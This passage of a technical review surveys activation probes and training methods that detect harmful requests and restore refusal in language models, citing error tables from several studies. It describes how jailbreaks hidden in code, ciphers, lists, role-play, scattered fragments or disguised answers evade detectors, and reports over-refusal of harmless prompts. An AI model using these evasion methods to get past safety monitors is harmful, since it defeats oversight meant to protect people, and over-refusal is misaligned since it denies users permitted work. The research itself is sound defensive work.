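An activation detector can miss a harmful request, just as a text filter does. In the list experiment, the probe reading stayed high at the harmful question but faded at the end of the input, so a detector that reads only the end can miss the question, as the model can. The researchers also knew where the harmful question was, whereas a deployed detector has to find it.

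One solution is to score every token, but the detector then has to combine the scores. Suppose that 10 harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 990 \times (-1)}{1000} = -0.94$$

which is almost the same as the −1 for a wholly harmless text. The maximum is 5, so it reveals the harmful passage.

Kramár and colleagues compared such methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They inserted short harmful requests into large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the error rates, in percent, of the probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an ordinary text classifier on the prompts.

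| How the detector combines tokens | Harmful requests missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Both overall averages missed most of the attacks. Using only the highest scores can flag harmless code, because a few stray high scores are enough to trigger the probe in a prompt of nearly a million tokens. Averaging over short windows smooths out isolated spikes without diluting the scores of a harmful sentence. Kramár's team set all the probes' thresholds on short prompts, so thresholds chosen for long ones might reduce these differences.

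More training data can also solve the problem. A probe that used the learned weighted average and was trained on long prompts missed only 1.3 percent of the attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The window method needed only short training prompts. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Harmful requests can be wrapped in narratives as well as in long code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked the requests into narratives, the window probe missed 42 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 21 percent. Harm stayed readable in the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, but there the request kept its original wording. Working a request into a narrative can change that wording, which may leave fewer openly harmful tokens for a probe to find.

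### Reading many components separately

Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads the answer-start position, where the refusal signal is often weak. It uses the separate outputs of the model's components instead of their sum. Suppose an attack leaves one attention head contributing 3 to the refusal direction and pushes another to −3. Their sum is zero, but the first head still gives a strong reading.

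For each component, the detector measures how much of the output lies along the refusal direction and compares this with typical values for harmless prompts. It then averages the highest scores. In Llama-3-8B, it uses the top 875 of 1,055 components, so it discards few of them. (That model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the detector must read some other components too.)

The researchers call the method training-free because it doesn't train a classifier, but it still needs labelled prompts to select the components and set the threshold.

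They tested it on ten public datasets and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed harmful requests and false alarms. With Llama-3-8B, it averaged 0.888, against 0.880 for the trained text classifier WildGuard and 0.666 for Llama Guard 4. The small lead over WildGuard depends on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user messages. Without that dataset, WildGuard would be slightly ahead.

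False alarms are a more serious weakness. The detector passed only 42 percent of a set of harmless requests that safety systems often refuse, so a service that used it would block more than half of them. Llama-3-8B itself answered even fewer, 33 percent.

### Following the signal through the request

A detector can also look for patterns across neighbouring tokens and layers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first used patching to find where the refusal signal is strongest. The researchers paired harmful and harmless prompts, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, and recorded whether the model refused.

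In Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers at the token right after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60 percent of cases at the best depth. Copying three layers at the final token peaked at around 30 percent. The researchers conclude that the model builds its refusal just after the harmful word, and that the signal weakens on the way to the final token. They call this path the refusal trajectory.

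The copied activation carries information about the bomb, which later tokens can use to form a refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the refusal itself forms so early, and the result also fits the view that models represent harm at the request and form the refusal afterwards. This hardly matters for a detector, since activations within the request carry a strong signal either way.

The SALO detector takes as input the activations of every token in about ten middle layers. It slides small filters over them, each covering three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens, and keeps the highest response of each filter. The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from which they had removed known attacks. They set the threshold so that SALO wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test set with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

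The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that SALO and three simpler detectors caught in Llama-3.1-8B at the same false alarm rate.

| Detector | Plain request | Supplied opening | Tuned suffix | Automatically written wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| Difference in means, last token | 13.3 | 16.9 | 0.4 | 18.0 |
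| Difference in means, average of all tokens | 31.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last-token detector caught few plain harmful requests, so its failure on the attacks is weak evidence about where a detector should read activations. Hu and colleagues ran a better test by changing only one step of SALO. When they replaced the highest response with an average, detection of the automatically written wrappers fell from 100 percent to zero.

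A high detection rate can be misleading. The detector in the bottom row, which averages over all tokens, flagged every attack but fewer than a third of the plain harmful requests, and on XSTest it separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance. It was probably responding to the attack text rather than the harm. The researchers didn't test harmless requests in the same wrappers, so some of SALO's success could also come from responding to the attack text.

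SALO's advantage over a linear probe also varies by model. On the automatically written wrappers, the two were almost equal in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but in Mistral-7B the probe caught 32 percent and SALO 99 percent.

### Reading the answer as well

A detector that keeps reading activations while the model writes its answer has more chances to find harm. This could help with requests in code, for which *HARC* found almost no harm signal in the prompt but a moderate one in the answer.

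*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system of this kind that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text, and past the answer classifier by having the model disguise its answer. The new system judges the answer together with the prompt.

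A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the final score weights the two scores roughly equally. In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

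Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the two-stage system with the probe. They found one attack that obtained substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. A similar two-stage system without the probe had let through five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 such attacks, so finding only one doesn't establish that the probe made the system more robust. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the system with the probe needed about an eighth as much.

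A detector that reads the model's answer can flag the model for refusing, as one that used *HARC*'s answer-side harm direction would. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing conversations into short passages and labelling each one, so the probe can learn that a request is harmful while the refusal after it is not.

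The probe was built for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than the models in most interpretability experiments. It keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages. A text monitor using another large model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7 percent. The probe was trained on labels produced in the same way as those in the test, which may explain part of its lead. Running it on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users.

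### When almost every request is harmless

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and it flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

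$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent for half of the flags to be correct. The rates of 5 and 10 percent in the tests above are useful for comparing detectors but are far too high for blocking ordinary traffic.

This is one reason to use a probe as a first stage. Suppose a second classifier checks the flagged requests, also catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, and makes its errors independently of the probe. It keeps 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of correct flags rises to about 45 percent. The improvement is smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that a probe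 and a text classifier share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do.

Kramár and colleagues likewise used Gemini 2.5 Flash only for prompts their probe was uncertain about. Together, the probe and Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They tolerated more false alarms on cybersecurity questions, and the window probe flagged 6.7 percent of the harmless ones.

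Even the 0.05 percent of queries flagged in Anthropic's trial could include many mistakes. If 1 query in 10,000 had been harmful and the system had caught every one, only a fifth of its flags would have been correct. The actual share of harmful queries is unknown.

### Where detection breaks down

A threshold that works on one set of prompts can fail badly on another. In Schwarz's matched-pair tests, the probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the harmless one. But with thresholds set on ordinary harmful prompts, they flagged 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests and also 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones on the same topics. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to refuse less, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

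The same probes seldom flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a low false alarm rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate for a security analyst who works with malware every day. Other kinds of probe trained on the same ordinary prompts flagged fewer of the matched harmless requests, but they caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 23 to 33 percent, averaged across the two classes. Training the probes on matched pairs worked much better, but developers would have to know in advance which legitimate work resembles misuse. Schwarz also notes that a probe can't verify whether a user is authorised to do what they ask.

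Code and ciphers are a problem for a different reason, since they may leave no harm signal to read. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding encoded requests first or adding a text filter. Activation detectors may still have an advantage when the model can read the cipher. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and others in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

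Attackers can also search for inputs that a particular detector scores as harmless. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

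## Training and steering that tie recognised harm to refusal

Developers can train a model so that its harm signal leads more reliably to refusal, whereas a detector blocks requests without changing the model. *HARC* trains Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B this way, and its results also test whether models answer nested requests because a harm signal fails to produce a refusal. If so, strengthening the link should help most where the signal is strong and little where it is almost absent, as it seems to be in code.

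### A loss that raises both signals

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the activation's cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its similarity with the refusal direction at a template token after it. For a harmful training prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

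with $m = 0.5$. This is a hinge loss. Each term shrinks as the similarity rises and stays at zero once it reaches 0.5. A prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a loss of $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$, most of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which pushes both similarities down to zero.

The same losses apply to the answer-side directions, so harm the model detects only while answering should also come with a refusal signal. Two more terms train the model to write stock refusals to harmful prompts and penalise changes in its answers to harmless ones.

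The loss raises both signals on the same prompts, but neither term depends on the other. For example, a prompt with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with 0.1 and 0.4. A model could therefore minimise the loss without making refusal depend on harm. The paper calls this coupling but acknowledges that it is indirect.

After training, the two directions were more similar in the layers where the researchers applied the loss (25 to 28 of 32 in Llama). Most of these layers are in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues had excluded because a direction there may affect only the wording of a refusal. The greater similarity is therefore weak evidence that recognised harm now leads to refusal earlier in the computation.

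### How well it works, and at what cost

The researchers tested four kinds of attack, which used persuasion, automatic rewriting, nested fiction and code. A language model rated each answer from 1 for declining to 5 for full compliance. What the paper calls the attack success rate is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average rating} - 1}{4}$$

The score is 0.25 if a quarter of the answers comply fully and the rest are refusals, or if every answer gets a 2, the rating for a warning or general remarks. A score of 0.350 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 35 percent of the requests.

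The table shows the average score over the four attacks and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Method | Llama, attack score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9 | 0.632 | 9.1 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9 | 0.257 | 33.9 |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8 | 0.324 | 16.5 |
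| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3 | 0.509 | 5.7 |
| Representation bending | 0.078 | 87.8 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Conditional steering | 0.355 | 28.3 | 0.589 | 12.6 |
| Coupling harm and refusal | 0.092 | 3.5 | 0.133 | 2.6 |

Coupling had the best balance in both models. It cut the attack score by more than three quarters and made the models refuse fewer harmless prompts. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following hardly changed.

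The coupling terms account for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained the models without them, using only the stock refusals and the penalty for changing harmless answers, and tested them on three of the four attacks. This training lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling terms lowered it to 0.120. Training without the coupling terms therefore produced about 70 percent of the drop in Llama and about half of it in Qwen.

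The researchers also don't report whether training made answers to persona-framed prompts safer, although these prompts best fit the diagnosis. In Llama, they gave a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal, and after training their activations moved to the region of plain harmful requests. The closest case the researchers scored is nested fiction, where the score fell from 0.245 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.637 to 0.010 in Qwen.

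They also did not put harmless requests into the attack wrappers. XSTest consists of plain prompts, so a model that had learned to refuse anything in a fictional frame could still do well on it.

### Why code hardly improved

On requests written as code, coupling lowered the score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. After training, the activations for these requests were still close to those for harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that coupling can only amplify a harm signal that already exists.

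The conclusion is plausible, but one of their arguments for it is wrong. They say that an activation nearly perpendicular to the two directions gives the loss almost nothing to work with, because the gradient, which tells training how to change the activation, grows with the component along the direction. For a cosine similarity the opposite is true. If $c$ is the similarity between an activation $h$ and a direction, the gradient has length

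$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which is largest when $c = 0$. Had the training data included harmful code prompts, the loss would have pushed them hard towards both directions.

A better explanation is that training on other prompts doesn't carry over. The researchers checked that the training data contained none of the attack prompts used in the tests. If a model learned to add half of its harm signal to its refusal signal, a persona prompt with a harm signal of 4 would raise the refusal signal by 2, while a code prompt with a harm signal of 0.2 would raise it by only 0.1. More varied training examples might therefore help, and the researchers suggest including disguised prompts when computing the directions.

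The small drop also understates the effect of coupling. Refusal training with only the penalty worsened the code scores, raising them to 0.390 in Llama and 0.490 in Qwen. Compared with those models, the coupled models scored 0.10 and 0.15 lower. The models must have had some signal that coupling could strengthen, though it may have been specific to this kind of wrapper.

*HARC* predicted that the answer-side loss would matter most for code, since the harm signal there appears mainly during the answer. In Llama, training with only the answer-side loss gave a better (lower) code score than training with only the prompt-side loss, 0.220 against 0.270. In Qwen it gave a worse one, 0.330 against 0.270. Using both losses gave a worse code score than using either alone in both models, so the argument for combining them depends on reducing refusals of harmless prompts. In Llama, the combination refused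 3.5 percent of these prompts, against 3.9 percent with the prompt-side loss alone, a difference of about one prompt.

Preference training, which used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to ordinary requests, had a larger effect on code. Applied after coupling, it lowered the code score to 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen. Llama's programming score barely changed, so it had not started refusing code in general. Perhaps its activations held more information about harm in code than the harmfulness direction captured, or perhaps it now refused any request in this code wrapper, harmful or not. In Qwen, the combination was not better overall, because the average over all four attacks rose from 0.133 to 0.260.

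Coupling did more for code in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where the code score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. Larger models may represent a program's purpose better, giving coupling more signal to strengthen, but the paper reports no harm readings for code at this size. Qwen2.5-72B improved less, from 0.632 to 0.438, and its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4 to 3.5 percent.

### Changing the harmful answer instead

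Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach that doesn't depend on recognising a harmful request. They trained on harmful answers, often with the request removed. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activation on such an answer and $h$ the activation of the model in training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\, \cos(h, h_0)\big)$$

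so training turns the activation until it is perpendicular to the original. A second term keeps activations on harmless conversations and on correct refusals close to what they were. The model then tends to produce a refusal or incoherent text when it would otherwise have continued a harmful answer.

Circuit breakers suit attacks that work after the answer has begun. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 85 percent of harmful requests, and the version with circuit breakers complied with 3 percent. Circuit breakers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary user requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Over five kinds of test, the average attack success rate was 32.6 percent for the original model, 3.1 percent with circuit breakers, and 9.0 percent with a linear probe that stopped the answer at the first token it flagged. The probe had the same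 rate of false refusals as circuit breakers.

In *HARC*'s comparison, circuit breakers worked well in Llama but much less well in Qwen, even after the researchers increased the amount and strength of training. How much circuit breakers reduce compliance with harmless prompts also depends on the test. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B complied with 86 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, about the same as the original model. On another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it complied with only 52 percent, compared with 92 percent for the original. *HARC* didn't use that second set, so its own method might also reduce compliance with harmless prompts in ways its tests didn't detect.

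Yousefpour and colleagues proposed representation bending, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values without setting a target for them. Other terms in the training loss keep activations on safe text in place and draw the activations for harmful prompts towards one another, so that the model responds to them consistently. In their tests, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 87 percent before training to 82 percent after.

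That is hard to reconcile with *HARC*'s table, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused every harmless prompt. *HARC* reimplemented the method because the published training code didn't run with its software. Its formula squares the distances between activations, while the original doesn't. Without squaring, moving a harmful activation from a distance of 10 to 11 counts as much as moving it from 1 to 2. With squaring, it counts seven times as much ($121 - 100 = 21$ against $4 - 1 = 3$), so the push grows stronger as the distance increases. This may be one reason for the excessive refusals, though the models and other settings also differed. Whatever the cause, the low attack score of 0.019 doesn't count in the model's favour, because the model refuses everything.

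Conditional steering adds a refusal direction while the model runs, without changing its weights, but only when the prompt's activation meets a condition, such as resembling those of harmful prompts. In principle it is the most direct fix for a model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse. In *HARC*'s tests it barely reduced the attack scores and made Llama refuse 28 percent of the harmless prompts. However, the paper gives a refusal direction, a strength and a range of layers but no condition, so these tests may have been of ordinary steering, which is applied to every prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues later found that steering can restore refusal under role-play but can also make a model refuse most harmless requests.

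*HARC* reports that later fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo its method, and it tests no attacks designed to defeat the method. Tests without such attacks can be misleading. For example, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) argues that the original tests overestimated how well circuit breakers withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

### Preference training on lists

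Kim and colleagues repaired the list failure by training Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on 500 lists they made, each containing five questions with one harmful question in a random position. They used two methods: supervised training, which taught the models to imitate a good response, and preference training, which taught them to favour a safe response over a harmful one. The table shows attack success rates in percent on lists of 12 questions, averaged over different positions of the harmful question.

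| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 28.3 |
| Supervised | 23.8 | 10.0 |
| Preference | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The improvement from preference training carried over to longer lists and to kinds of harmless question that were not in the training data. Llama's accuracy on lists of maths problems rose from 76 to 79 percent and Phi-4's fell from 94 to 93 percent, so the models had not learned to refuse requests just because they were lists. Kim and colleagues didn't test lists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would be more likely.

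They take the difference between the two methods as evidence about the cause. If the models had seen too few lists in training, showing them good responses to lists should have been enough. It wasn't, so they conclude that the original training gave too little reward for refusing the harmful question in a list.

But preference training could work better whatever the original cause. Suppose the two responses in a pair give the same answers to the four harmless questions, and that the log-probabilities of those answers add up to −40. Refusing the harmful question adds −3 and answering it adds −1. Preference training works on the difference between the two totals:

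$$(-40 - 3) - (-40 - 1) = -2$$

Preference training compares a preferred response with one to avoid. The harmless answers cancel out in this comparison, so the training concentrates on the harmful item. Supervised training raises the probability of the whole response, so much of its effect goes into the harmless answers, and it never shows the model a response to avoid. For the same reasons, preference training could also help a model that had merely seen too few lists.

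To test the proposed cause, researchers could apply the same preference training to single questions and then test the models on lists. If this worked as well as training on lists, the models would not have needed a stronger preference for refusing in lists specifically. If it failed, the training would have to include lists, but the reason could still be that the models had seen too few lists.

### Which repair fits which failure?

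When a harmful request is nested in a list or role-play, models seem to detect the harm but don't refuse, so training and steering should strengthen the link between detection and refusal. Preference training has strong results for lists. Tying detection to refusal is also promising for role-play, but it has not been tested directly on personas with harmless counterparts.

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce the same failure in plain requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless data such as general instructions and maths problems. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. They trained linear probes on each original model and applied the probes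 unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the request, every version kept at least 97 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal typically kept 38 percent, and the others 87 percent. This loss was greatest for requests that the model went on to answer. Requests from other sources also lost some separation at the last token of the request, but much less than at the last token before the answer.

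This supports repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing, rather than teaching these models again what is harmful. Cao and colleagues changed no activations, so their work doesn't show whether such a repair would work or whether the surviving harm signal can restore refusal.

When a request is written as code or in a cipher, the model may barely detect the harm. Training therefore has to include both harmful and harmless requests in that form, so that the model learns to tell them apart instead of responding only to the format. Tülu-3's training is somewhat encouraging, because the model became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests when refusing encoded text.

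The most direct evidence on overridden refusals is for circuit breakers, which still worked when someone else had written the opening of the answer. To keep refusals from turning into harmful answers, Tian and colleagues train on the whole refusal, not just its first words. They report less harmful compliance in models fine-tuned on harmful code, and average over-refusal across five models fell from 10.5 to 2.7 percent. Coupling might also help, since part of its loss applies to the answer, but *HARC* didn't test it with a supplied opening.
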